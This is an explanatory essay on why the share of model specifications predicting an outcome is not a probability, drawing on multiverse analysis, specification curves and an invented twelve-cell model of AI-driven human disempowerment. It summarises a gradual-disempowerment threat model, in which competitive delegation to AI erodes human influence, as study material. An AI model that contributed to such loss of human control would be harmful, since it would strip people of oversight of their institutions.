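# Why the share of model specifications predicting an outcome is not a probability

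## What does it mean that most specifications predict an outcome?

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence sometimes build a formal model, run it under many combinations of assumptions, and report something like "most specifications yield human disempowerment". A model here is a set of equations or rules that turns assumptions into a prediction. A specification is one complete set of choices about everything the model leaves open, so it yields one prediction. Disempowerment means a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture.

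The quoted sentence can be read in two ways. It can mean that more than half of the specifications in the family (the whole set that the researchers ran) end in disempowerment. Anyone with the code can check that, and it would stay true if all AI development stopped tomorrow. The sentence can also mean that disempowerment will probably happen in the world. Someone who reads it this way and takes "most" to mean 70% now has a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 0.7 that disempowerment will happen.

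The first reading is based on a share, which is the number of specifications that predict the outcome divided by the number in the family. A researcher can change this share by adding a few specifications, but that doesn't make the outcome any more or less likely. The share looks like a credence because both lie between 0 and 1 and people write both as percentages.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

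The practice of running every combination comes from statistics. After collecting data, a researcher still has to decide which observations to drop, how to code each variable and which kind of regression to fit. Several choices are usually defensible and can give different results, but a published paper traditionally reports only one set of them. Multiverse analysis means running and reporting all the combinations that the researcher judges reasonable. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, break the procedure into four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, combine them and discard the implausible or invalid combinations, then run the analysis once for each combination that remains. Before any are discarded, the number of combinations is the product of the number of options for each decision, so ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 specifications.

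The term "multiverse analysis" comes from a 2016 re-analysis of a study on women's fertility and their political and religious attitudes. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026) look back on that re-analysis, which Gelman worked on, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* The re-analysts took their options from earlier papers by the original researchers and arrived at 120 to 210 specifications. They wanted to show that the original researchers could plausibly have analysed the data differently and reached another result. Rohrer and colleagues describe the method as a tool for reflection and criticism more than a way of summing up evidence.

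A specification curve is a sorted plot of such a family's results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced it in *Specification Curve* (2015) and applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people than hurricanes with masculine names, supposedly because people find feminine names less threatening. They listed five decisions that a reasonable analyst could have made differently, such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms, which gave them 1,728 specifications. In the upper panel of their plot, each dot is one specification's estimate of the extra deaths, and the estimates are sorted from smallest to largest. Marks directly below each dot, in the lower panel, show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether an option's marks cluster at one end.

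The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from about one fewer death to twelve more. Only about twenty specifications gave an estimate of fewer deaths, so the effect was in the direction originally claimed in nearly 99% of them. But only 37 specifications, about 2%, gave a statistically significant effect. Both percentages are correct, and a headline could use either, depending on what the writer counts as "predicting the outcome".

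Simonsohn and colleagues use the data to attach a probability to the family of specifications as a whole. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between name and deaths, and re-run all 1,728 specifications. Repeating this many times shows how the curve would look if names made no difference, so they can measure how unusual the real curve is. The same test can't be done for a model of the future, because there are no recorded outcomes to shuffle.

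Families of this kind used to take effort to build. AI agents can now build them with almost none, as Jessica Hullman observes in the post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*. Shares are already the natural way to report them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) covers ten assessments of empirical papers and gives, for each published result, the percentage of specifications in which it "survives", meaning it keeps its sign and stays statistically significant. One result kept its sign in all 216 specifications but survived in 30% of them.

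### Twelve specifications of disempowerment

The outcome in this report's opening sentence belongs to a line of work on competitive delegation, in which firms, states and individuals hand decisions to AI because those who do so get ahead of those who don't. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. Wages make up around 60% of US output. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, a company that insists on close human oversight falls behind, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others, since economic power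 buys political influence. None of this requires an AI system to rebel, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

They make their argument in words, but others have put parts of it into equations. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), human supervision of machine work is unstable, and in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the value of human cooperation goes to zero as AI stops depending on people.

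A small invented example is easier to analyze than any of these. Suppose a researcher has a model of competitive delegation with three open questions.

- Competition among the firms and states that adopt AI is either strong or weak.
- Delegation is either irreversible or reversible, that is, people either can or cannot take back a decision once they have handed it over.
- The need for human work is absent, temporary or permanent.

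Two assumptions with two options each and a third with three options give 12 specifications, and the researcher runs them all. In the model, if institutions don't need human work, disempowerment follows unless competition is weak and delegation is reversible. If competition is strong, an organisation that takes its decisions back loses to its rivals, so in practice none does. If delegation is irreversible, weak competition only slows the process. A temporary need for human work delays the result but doesn't change it. If the need is permanent, institutions keep depending on people, and disempowerment follows only if competition is strong and delegation is irreversible.

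| Competition | Delegation | Need for human work absent | Need temporary | Need permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Irreversible | Disempowerment | Disempowerment | Disempowerment |
| Strong | Reversible | Disempowerment | Disempowerment | No |
| Weak | Irreversible | Disempowerment | Disempowerment | No |
| Weak | Reversible | No | No | No |

Seven of the twelve cells (58%) end in disempowerment, so the researcher can truthfully write that most specifications yield human disempowerment.

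The hurricane family varies how one set of data is handled, and a careful analyst might accept either keeping or dropping an extreme storm. This family includes contradictory claims about the world, such as "Delegation is irreversible" and its rival in the table. *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multiverse analysis as several analyses of the same raw data, which excludes a batch of simulations under different settings, though many researchers use the word more loosely. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) warns that even an ordinary multiverse misleads when its alternatives are not truly arbitrary, and rival claims about the future are far from arbitrary. Statisticians' cautions about their own families therefore apply at least as strongly here.

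### The illusion of probability

Two people can accept every cell of the table and trust the model behind it, yet have very different credences in disempowerment. One is convinced that institutions will always need human work and that competition will stay weak. Both cells that fit those beliefs predict no disempowerment, so this person's credence is close to zero. The other expects fierce competition and thinks the need for human work will soon end. All four cells that fit those beliefs predict disempowerment, so this person's credence is close to one. Neither has misread the table, and learning that 58% of its cells predict disempowerment gives neither a reason to change their credence to 58%.

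Readers are still swayed by how many specifications produce a result. Hall and colleagues, who surveyed 43 articles with plots of multiverse results, call this effect an "illusion of probability". The probabilistic interpretation, as they call it, treats every specification as equally likely to be correct, so a result that turns up more often is more likely to be correct. They give three reasons against it. Somebody chose the specifications in a report, so they are not a random sample of all the reasonable ones. The specifications are not statistically independent of one another. Authors and readers may also disagree about whether some of them are valid.

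All three reasons also apply to the twelve cells. The researcher picked the three questions and their options by hand. The cells share everything in the model that the researcher did not vary. And a labour economist might well reject the whole column in which human work is not needed.

It is less clear how common the illusion is. Hall and colleagues suspect that many readers have it, based on cases they came across in published reports, but they did not test this by experiment. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, offer some indirect support. They distinguish an "estimate-centric" position, the view that results mean something apart from the specifications that produced them, from a "specification-centric" one, the view that a result makes sense only together with its specification. They cite a review that found the estimate-centric position in about a quarter of multiverse analyses. The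 analysts in that quarter may not all be reading frequencies as probabilities, but the estimate-centric position makes it easy to do so.

The form of the plot also makes the share look like a probability. A density plot draws a smooth curve that is highest where the most specifications landed. Readers who have taken a statistics course have seen many such curves, and in nearly all of them height represented probability. Linde, Sun and Chan consider the illusion especially strong in density plots because they leave out the individual specifications. A specification curve shows them, but with 1,728 columns nobody can trace a dot to its options, and Simonsohn and colleagues printed only a sample of the specifications. A bare share such as "58%" omits both the specifications and the shape of the results, and it is written the same way as a forecast.

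Some technical writers now rule out the inference in advance. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), for instance, includes a footnote stating that it does not assume random sampling of the specifications or any direct probabilistic meaning for their frequencies. Such a footnote makes clear that the mathematics doesn't rely on the inference, but it probably does little to help someone who sees the percentage in an abstract.

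### Reading each result only as possible

Hall and colleagues propose a different reading of the results, which they call possibilistic. Any result that appears in the family is a possible result of reasonable choices. How often it appears does not by itself make it more or less likely to be correct. To say more than that a result is possible, a researcher has to judge whether the specifications that produced it are valid.

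Under this proposal, the conclusion for the invented example is that disempowerment is possible, and so is its absence. The conclusion would be the same if 1 of the 12 specifications predicted disempowerment or if 11 did. This is the proposal's merit, because the share depends on how the researcher filled in the list and no longer affects the conclusion.

Rohrer and colleagues agree about the problem but doubt that reading the results as possibilities solves it. Their first point is that this reading makes sense only if every specification in the family is justified, because somebody who rejects a specification need not regard its result as possible. In the table's column where the need for human work is permanent, for example, disempowerment occurs in only one of four cells, the one with strong competition and irreversible delegation. A critic may object that this cell is incoherent, because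 if institutions cannot do without people, people keep some hold over them and can take back whatever they have delegated. If the critic is right, the column no longer contains disempowerment, and "possible even if human work stays necessary" becomes "does not happen if human work stays necessary". The share is less fragile in this one respect, since removing the cell changes it only from 7 of 12 to 6 of 11.

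In a large family the requirement becomes very hard to meet. Some published multiverse analyses contain thousands of specifications, and a few contain billions, too many for anyone to have examined one by one. With enough specifications, almost every result will occur in at least one of them, perhaps only in a combination of choices that the researchers would reject if they looked at it.

Reading the results as possibilities is also unattractive, even when every specification is justified, because most readers knew that both outcomes were possible before the researcher ran the model. Rohrer and colleagues add that journals reward papers that confirm something, which makes it hard to blame readers, or even authors, for giving in to the probabilistic interpretation. These incentives don't make that interpretation valid, but they suggest that telling people to think in possibilities will not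 work well by itself.

Better tools may help somewhat. Hall and colleagues suggested plots designed to show possibilities, such as probability boxes, which show bounds instead of a single distribution, but found no multiverse report that used them. Hullman later helped to build Milliways, a tool that does. It separates the spread across specifications from the statistical uncertainty within each one, and it lets readers narrow the set to the specifications they find credible. Rohrer and colleagues point out that this leaves the work to readers.

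A researcher can learn more from the twelve cells than that disempowerment is possible. It occurs in 5 of the 6 cells with strong competition and 2 of the 6 with weak competition, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap is the same between irreversible and reversible delegation, and between an absent and a permanent need for human work, so no one choice dominates. *When AI Analysts Disagree* uses the same measure, the spread in survival across the options of the most decisive choice, and finds values from 15 to 93 points among the papers with any surviving specification. In the twelve-cell example, the model never produces disempowerment when competition is weak and delegation is reversible, and always does when competition is strong and delegation is irreversible, whatever the need for human work. These results hold however many cells the researcher adds elsewhere in the table. To get from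 them to a credence, a person still has to judge how likely each combination is, and the twelve runs provide no evidence about that.

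## When would the share equal a probability?

Anyone who has judged how likely each specification is to be right can use the law of total probability to turn the table into a credence. The law applies to any list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. To use it, they multiply each possibility's probability by the probability of the outcome if that possibility is true, then add up the products.

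Here the possibilities are the n specifications of a family, plus one more, because perhaps none of them describes the world well enough for its prediction to be trusted. That extra possibility is the catch-all. Write c for the credence that the catch-all is true and q for the probability of disempowerment if it is. Write p₁ for the probability that specification 1 gives to disempowerment, and w₁ for its weight, which here means the probability that specification 1 is right, given that some member of the family is. The weights w₁ to wₙ sum to one. Then

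P(disempowerment) = (1 − c) × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) + c × q

If k specifications predict disempowerment, the share is k/n. Four conditions together turn the formula into k/n:

- The specifications exclude one another. Otherwise the sum counts any world that fits two of them twice.
- They cover every possibility. Then c is 0 and only w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ is left.
- They are equally probable. Then every weight is 1/n and the sum is the plain average of the p's.
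- Each one either predicts the outcome with certainty or rules it out. Then every p is 1 or 0, and their average is k/n.

Hall and colleagues are right that specifications are not statistically independent, but the share can equal a probability without independence because the law of total probability doesn't require it. Mutually exclusive possibilities can't be independent anyway (unless one has probability zero), since learning that one is true shows that the others are false. Dependence matters when somebody treats the results of several specifications as separate pieces of evidence.

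### What happens when a condition fails

The twelve cells exclude one another if the researcher words the options carefully. Otherwise, they can overlap. If "absent" means the need for human work ends within ten years and "temporary" means it ends within fifty, a world where it ends in five years fits both columns.

Families of statistical analyses can fail this condition more deeply, because their members may not be rivals. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) gives the example of salary and gender. An analysis without control variables measures the whole association, including any part that arises because men and women choose different careers. An analysis that controls for job and education measures the association among people with the same job and education. Both can be correct at once, so it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that one is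 right instead of the other. Rognon-Vael and Rossell write that a summary mixing the two has "no natural interpretation".

Now suppose that the specifications do exclude one another but give probabilities rather than definite outcomes. Seven of the twelve give disempowerment a probability of 55%, and the other five give it 5%. A researcher who counts a specification as predicting disempowerment whenever it makes it more likely than not will report a share of 58%. With equal weights and no catch-all, the probability is (7 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.05) / 12, or 34%, so disempowerment is unlikely even though most specifications predict it. The share can also be too low. If the seven were certain of disempowerment and the other five each gave it 45%, the probability would be 77%. Under this counting rule, a share of 58% is compatible with any average from about 29% to 79%, because the count rounds every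 probability to zero or one.

In the original table, where the outcome in every cell is certain, the share equals the probability of disempowerment if all the cells are equally likely. Weighting the cells equally means giving even odds to strong competition, even odds to irreversible delegation, and one chance in three to each option about human work. Few people who had thought about the three questions would choose exactly those numbers. Someone might instead treat the questions as independent and give a probability of 0.9 to strong competition, 0.8 to irreversible delegation and 0.2 to a permanent need for human work. If the need is not permanent, disempowerment is avoided only when competition is weak and delegation is reversible, so its probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. If the need is permanent, disempowerment requires both strong competition and irreversible delegation, so its probability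 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The total probability is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.72, or about 93%.

Someone else, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, gets 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.06, or 21%. Treating the questions as independent is itself a judgement, and a doubtful one if fierce competition also makes delegation harder to reverse. Without that assumption, a person has to assign probabilities to the twelve cells directly, which takes eleven numbers instead of four.

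The hardest condition to meet is that the family covers every possibility. Simonsohn and colleagues concede that a specification curve will never include every valid analysis, partly because nobody can think of them all in one sitting. A model of the future also leaves out every possible future in which an assumption shared by all its cells is false.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a rough way to quantify this. It examines scientific arguments that some catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, is extremely unlikely. Such an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, the model built on the theory is inadequate, or the calculation contains a mistake. The probability that the argument is sound is therefore the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory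 is, and that the calculation is correct. The last deserves more doubt than it usually gets, because audits cited in the paper found error rates of around 88% in spreadsheets in real use.

Suppose a reader of the twelve-cell model chooses 0.8, 0.9 and 0.97 for these factors. Their product is about 0.70, which leaves 30% for the catch-all. With equal weights inside the family, the seven cells contribute 0.7 × 7/12, or 41 percentage points. The catch-all adds between 0 and 30 points, depending on q, so the probability lies between 41% and 71%. Running more cells of the same model doesn't narrow this range, because its width is c. A reader who forgets the catch-all and says 58% implicitly assumes that q is also 58%, meaning that disempowerment is as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right.

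### Any credence fits a divided table

The weights above gave 93% and 21%, and other weights can give any probability strictly between 0% and 100%. Suppose that the specifications exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that k of the n specifications predict disempowerment with certainty while the other n − k rule it out, with at least one on each side. For any number t strictly between 0 and 1, we can give each of the k specifications a weight of t/k and each of the others a weight of (1 − t)/(n − k). These weights are all positive and sum to t + (1 − t) = 1. The probability of disempowerment is the total weight of the specifications that predict it, which is k × t/k = t.

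So any credence strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with the table, as long as both groups of cells keep some positive weight. For example, the credence is 1% if each of the seven cells gets a weight of about 0.14% and each of the other five gets 19.8%.

Even if the three questions must be independent, the weights can still give any probability of disempowerment. Suppose strong competition has probability a, irreversible delegation has probability b, and the need for human work is permanent with probability one half. The probability of disempowerment is then ½(a + b − ab) + ½ab, which simplifies to (a + b)/2. Setting both a and b to any chosen probability t gives t. Someone who sets both to 7/12 gets the share, 58%, by coincidence, without believing that the twelve cells are equally probable. The four conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for the probability to equal the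 share.

Some credences are still more reasonable than others. A person with good evidence that competition is strong can't reasonably choose just any value of a.

### Why unanimity is not certainty

If all twelve cells predicted disempowerment, any weights that sum to one would give the same answer inside the family, and the formula would reduce to 1 − c(1 − q). With a catch-all of 30%, the probability would range from 70% to 100%, and would be 85% if disempowerment is as likely as not when the model fails.

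Ord and colleagues make the same point about the opposite end of the scale. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the reader's probability should be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even an argument that a catastrophe is impossible shows this only if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument also lower an extremely high estimate.

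They also observe that a second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. A thirteenth cell that agrees with the other twelve reduces the doubt much less, because it uses the same theory and code.

### Random draws from a distribution the modeller believes

In Monte Carlo simulation, a common kind of computer experiment, the share of runs that produce an outcome estimates a probability of that outcome. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and the computer repeatedly draws a value for each and runs the model. Values that the modeller finds more plausible are drawn more often, so the draws already include the weights and each run can count equally.

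Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use this method to ask how surprised we should be to see no other civilisations. Their toy example multiplies nine unknown factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The factors are independent, and all values from 0 to 0.2 are equally plausible for each. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so the expected number of stars with civilisations is 100 and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they drew the factors at random instead, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

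That 21.45% is the probability of an empty galaxy for someone who believes those nine distributions and the model. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error would usually be less than one percentage point, and more draws would reduce it.

A grid of specifications for the same model gives a very different number. The grid divides each factor's range in half and uses the midpoint of each half, 0.05 or 0.15, so the nine factors make 512 specifications. The 512 combinations of halves exclude one another, cover the whole range and are equally probable under the distributions that Sandberg and colleagues assumed. Yet only 10 of the 512 runs, or 2%, make an empty galaxy more likely than not. These are the runs in which at most one factor takes the higher value. The grid fails the condition of certainty, because each combination of halves contains a range of possible galaxies, some much more likely to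 be empty than others, and a single run at the midpoints can't represent them all. The midpoints leave out the values near zero that make many of the randomly drawn galaxies empty.

Choosing specifications at random doesn't by itself turn the share into a credence either. When a family of specifications is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random subset of a few thousand. The share in that subset estimates the share in the whole family, not the probability of the outcome.

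Another exercise by Sandberg and colleagues falls between the two cases. The Drake equation multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, and many scientists have published guesses for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues drew one published guess per factor at random, multiplied them and repeated this many times. In 30% of the results, the expected number of civilisations was below one. This 30% is the probability of getting such a result when picking published guesses at random. Sandberg and colleagues take it as a summary of the research community's uncertainty, and suggest that people who take that community's views seriously should assign a probability of about one in three to our being alone. This is reasonable for someone who trusts the published guesses about equally, but someone who thinks most of the guesses about the origin of life are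 worthless has no reason to adopt the 30%.

### What the joint test measures

The joint test of a specification curve also produces a probability, but of getting certain results from the data. The test reduces the curve to one number. Simonsohn and colleagues try three: the median estimate, the share of estimates that point in the more common direction, and the share that point in that direction and are statistically significant. They calculate the number for the real data and for 500 data sets with the names shuffled. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled data sets with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

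For the hurricanes, 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets had at least as many significant specifications as the real data, so the p-value is 0.85. That is the probability of getting a share of significant results at least as large as the real 2% if names have no effect on deaths. Calculating the different probability that names have no effect would also require a credence in that hypothesis before seeing the data, and the probability of such a share if names do matter.

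Even a lopsided count can be weak evidence. Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates pointed towards more deaths from storms with feminine names, but the test gives that share a p-value of 0.156. All the specifications use the same storms, so an accidental pattern in the data pushes most of the estimates the same way. If all the specifications were the same regression, all the estimates from any shuffled data set would have the same sign.

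Simonsohn and colleagues found something close to this in a hiring experiment in which researchers answered real job advertisements with invented résumés under randomly assigned names. In all 90 specifications, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back. The p-value for this agreement is 0.125. The test counts ties as half, so about a quarter of the shuffled data sets also had all 90 estimates on one side. The evidence of discrimination is still strong, because 85 of the 90 estimates were statistically significant, and the p-value for that many significant estimates is below 0.002.

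The procedure worked well as a test of "no effect" in a simulation. In *Specification curve analysis*, the later published version of their paper, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson generated data with no real effect and analysed them with five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression alone found a significant effect more than 40% of the time, but the joint test did so about 5% of the time, as it should. Five specifications make a small family, but the result shows that the joint p-value can be accurate even when the p-values of the individual specifications are not.

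Interpreting the p-value is harder, partly because the three summaries can disagree. The hiring data also suggested that applicants with Black names gained less from a better résumé. The p-value for that claim was 0.030 using the median estimate and 0.162 using the share of significant results (13 of 90). Rohrer and colleagues question whether "no effect in any specification" is a sensible hypothesis to test, and whether it matches how researchers tend to read the result. Rognon-Vael and Rossell add that a single summary can hide large differences. They cite a specification curve analysis that found a practically negligible link between technology use and teenagers' well-being. According to a later re-analysis, the summary had averaged together different technologies, and the link was close to zero for television but large for some others, such as mobile phones.

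## Who decides what goes into the denominator?

The researcher sets the denominator by choosing which questions to leave open and which options to list for each. In the twelve-cell example, competition was either strong or weak. A colleague might add a third level with no competition, where governments enforce an agreement on how fast anyone may delegate. If none of the six new cells yields disempowerment, the share drops from 7 of 12 (58%) to 7 of 18 (39%). The researcher can no longer write that most specifications yield human disempowerment, although nobody has learned anything new about competition.

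Another colleague may find it implausible that institutions will need human work forever, and delete the column that assumes this. Then 6 of 8 cells predict the outcome, or 75%. With both changes, the share is 6 of 12, or 50%. All of these tables come from the same model, and a sensible person could defend any of them.

In a full grid, the share is the plain average of the shares at each level of any one question. If a question has L levels and the overall share is S, adding a level with share s changes the overall share to (L × S + s) / (L + 1). For competition, the new share is (2 × 7/12 + 0) / 3 = 7/18. The formula does not include the new level's plausibility, so a far-fetched option moves the share as much as a likely one. By contrast, the person who expected fierce competition and arrived at 93% might give the new agreement a probability of 5% and scale their other probabilities down.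 Their credence then drops by 5 points, to 88%, while the share drops by 19.

### Ranges and grids

Many open questions in a model are about numbers, so the researcher has to choose which range of values to cover and how to space them. Suppose organisations hand their remaining decisions to AI at a constant rate, and the model predicts disempowerment whenever the rate is above 0.1 per year. At that threshold, a decision stays with people for ten years on average. The researcher considers rates from 0.01 to 1. On a fine, evenly spaced grid, 91% of the specifications lie above the threshold. On a logarithmic grid, where each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, 50% do, because 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1 are both tenfold increases.

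Someone else might describe the same process by the average time before people hand over a decision, and vary that time from 1 to 100 years. If the times are evenly spaced, the share is 9%.

| Range of rates (per year) | Even grid of rates | Logarithmic grid | Even grid of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01 to 10 | 99% | 67% | 10% |
| 0.001 to 1 | 90% | 33% | 1% |

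All nine cases use the same equations and threshold. Raising the top of the range to 10 adds organisations that hand over the average decision within about five weeks. Few people would consider that the most likely case, but with evenly spaced rates, about 90% of the specifications then fall in the added part of the range.

### Does ignorance justify equal weights?

The researcher might reply that nobody knows which options are right, so the only fair way is to treat them all alike. This is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Jessica Hullman connects this idea to multiverse analysis in her post, writing that the differences between specifications should be truly arbitrary, "as if we have a flat prior over their plausibility".

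The principle works well for dice, because everyone agrees that the six similar faces are the possibilities to count. When people can divide the possibilities in more than one way, it can give different probabilities for the same outcome. Someone who knows nothing about competition and sees the options "strong" and "weak" gives strong competition a probability of 1/2. Adding the option "absent" lowers that probability to 1/3, although the person has learned nothing about competition.

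The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a well-known continuous version in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If we treat all edge lengths as equally likely, the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and an edge of at most 1 centimetre means an area of at most 1 square centimetre, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, and treating them all as equally likely gives 1/8. The rates and waiting times in the table have the same problem.

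The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that ignorance can sometimes determine which probability distribution to use. His example was an old puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle seems to be 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one draws it. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so enlarging the circle or moving it slightly shouldn't change the answer. Only one distribution of chords meets this requirement, and it gives 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague also tossed straws onto a circle on the floor, and the chord lengths matched that distribution.

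For a positive quantity whose unit is arbitrary, the same reasoning favours the logarithmic grid. Edge, area and volume then all give the same answer, as do rates and waiting times, so we no longer have to choose between 91% and 9%. We still have to choose the range. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so we can't calculate a probability for the cubes until we choose a smallest edge. With a minimum of 0.1 centimetres, the probability of an edge of at most 1 centimetre is 77%, and with a minimum of 0.01 it is 87%. In the table, the logarithmic column still runs from 33% to 67%. We also can't use a change of units to decide whether competition has two levels or three. Jaynes conceded that there were many problems to which he could not see how to apply the method unambiguously.

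So ignorance alone is no reason to give equal weights to the options on one particular list rather than another. The list can also influence people who choose their own weights. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen ran five studies in which people stated probabilities for a set of categories. The answers were biased towards equal probabilities for all the listed categories, so they changed when the experimenters divided the same possibilities differently. This happened with separate events and with ranges of a continuous quantity. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but experts in decision analysis showed it too. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little.

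A reader who sees three levels of competition may therefore put less weight on "strong" than a reader who sees two. A researcher who asks experts to weight the cells could check for this by showing half of them two levels and the other half three.

### "Neutral" samples of the future

Water planners have met this problem. They often work under "deep uncertainty", where the people involved can't agree on probabilities for the future. They simulate a river system under many sampled futures and often measure robustness as the share in which a policy or a water user does acceptably well. According to *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), a commentary from the DMDU Society, the field's professional association, analysts first treat the sampled futures as equally likely, then judge their relevance and likelihood later with the people affected.

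Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, examined how neutral this starting point is. They studied the Upper Colorado River Basin in the state of Colorado, where hundreds of rights holders compete for limited water and the law serves the oldest claims first. They sampled futures in four ways:

- around recent historical conditions
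- from climate projections
- from reconstructions of the distant past
- across a range wide enough to span the other three

The four samples led to different conclusions about which uncertain factors mattered most to water users, so a monitoring programme based on one sample might track the wrong factor. They also led to different conclusions about which users were the most robust. If robustness is the share of futures that are acceptable to a user, the choice of sample must have changed that share by different amounts for different users.

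A wider sample doesn't solve the problem. "Scenario-neutral" designs usually draw each factor evenly from its range and independently of the others, but the real factors depend on one another. According to Eos, the magazine that summarised the study, these implicit assumptions about ranges and correlations essentially cancel the neutrality. Counting the twelve cells equally also treats the three questions as independent.

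### Which specifications are justified?

One remedy is to include only specifications that can be justified. Del Giudice and Gangestad propose rules for doing so in statistical analyses. Two options are equivalent if they measure the same thing about equally well, concern the same effect, and estimate it with similar precision. Equivalent options belong in one family. If theory or evidence favours one option over another, the analyst should leave out the worse one or study it separately. If the analyst can't tell whether the options are equivalent, or which is better, they should examine them in separate families.

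This last rule answers the appeal to ignorance, because not knowing which option is better is different from knowing that they are equally good. The three questions about disempowerment clearly need separate families. Splitting the table by whether the need for human work is permanent gives 1 of 4 cells if it is and 6 of 8 if it isn't. Both figures are more informative than the combined 7 of 12, and neither requires deciding how many columns the table should have.

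A few decisions with unjustified options can leave most of the family unjustified, because the options multiply across decisions. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that if five decisions have two options each, and only one option per decision is justified, then 1 specification in 32, or 3%, is justified. With three options each, it is 1 in 243, or 0.4%. One of their examples is the study of technology use and teenagers' well-being, whose family included more than 15,000 measures of well-being that used only some of the items from the full questionnaires. One full questionnaire has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. A single item from it has an estimated reliability of 0.14.

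They also simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation raises depression with a true standardised effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for extreme values into 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, some of them in the wrong direction. Someone who relied on most of these estimates would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

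Much of the distortion came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and holding a common effect constant distorts the association between its causes. Here it tended to make the estimates negative. Applying the rules would leave 12 of the 1,216 specifications, six for an analyst who thinks fatigue is a common effect and six for one who thinks inflammation causes fatigue, which then causes depression. The estimates agreed within each group but disagreed between the two, so the open question was what causes fatigue, and running more specifications would not have answered it.

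Rohrer and colleagues think these distinctions make sense in theory but expect them to depend heavily on what each researcher knows. Every researcher may end up with their own family, and an unscrupulous one could call options equivalent whenever that helps the preferred result. Del Giudice and Gangestad had already said that researchers must publish their decisions and the reasons for each. Publishing the reasons makes cherry-picking easier to spot, but it doesn't produce agreement. Hullman sees no reason why people would agree on a whole family more easily than on a single analysis.

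A dispute in political science shows how widely researchers can disagree about which specifications to count. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, varied the control variables, the countries and periods in the sample, the measure of the outcome and several technical choices. Across 3.6 billion estimates on four topics, even the sign of many well-studied effects depended on the specification. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied in a letter, *Robustness is better assessed with a few thoughtful models than with billions of regressions* (2025). Her rules, as listed in Okubo's *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026), exclude inferior estimators, non-equivalent samples and outcome measures, and models that omit a confounder (a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome) or control for something that the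 supposed cause affects. In one of the four applications, 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed, or 1 in 80. According to *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), published by her university, LMU Munich, unjustified models can greatly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings.

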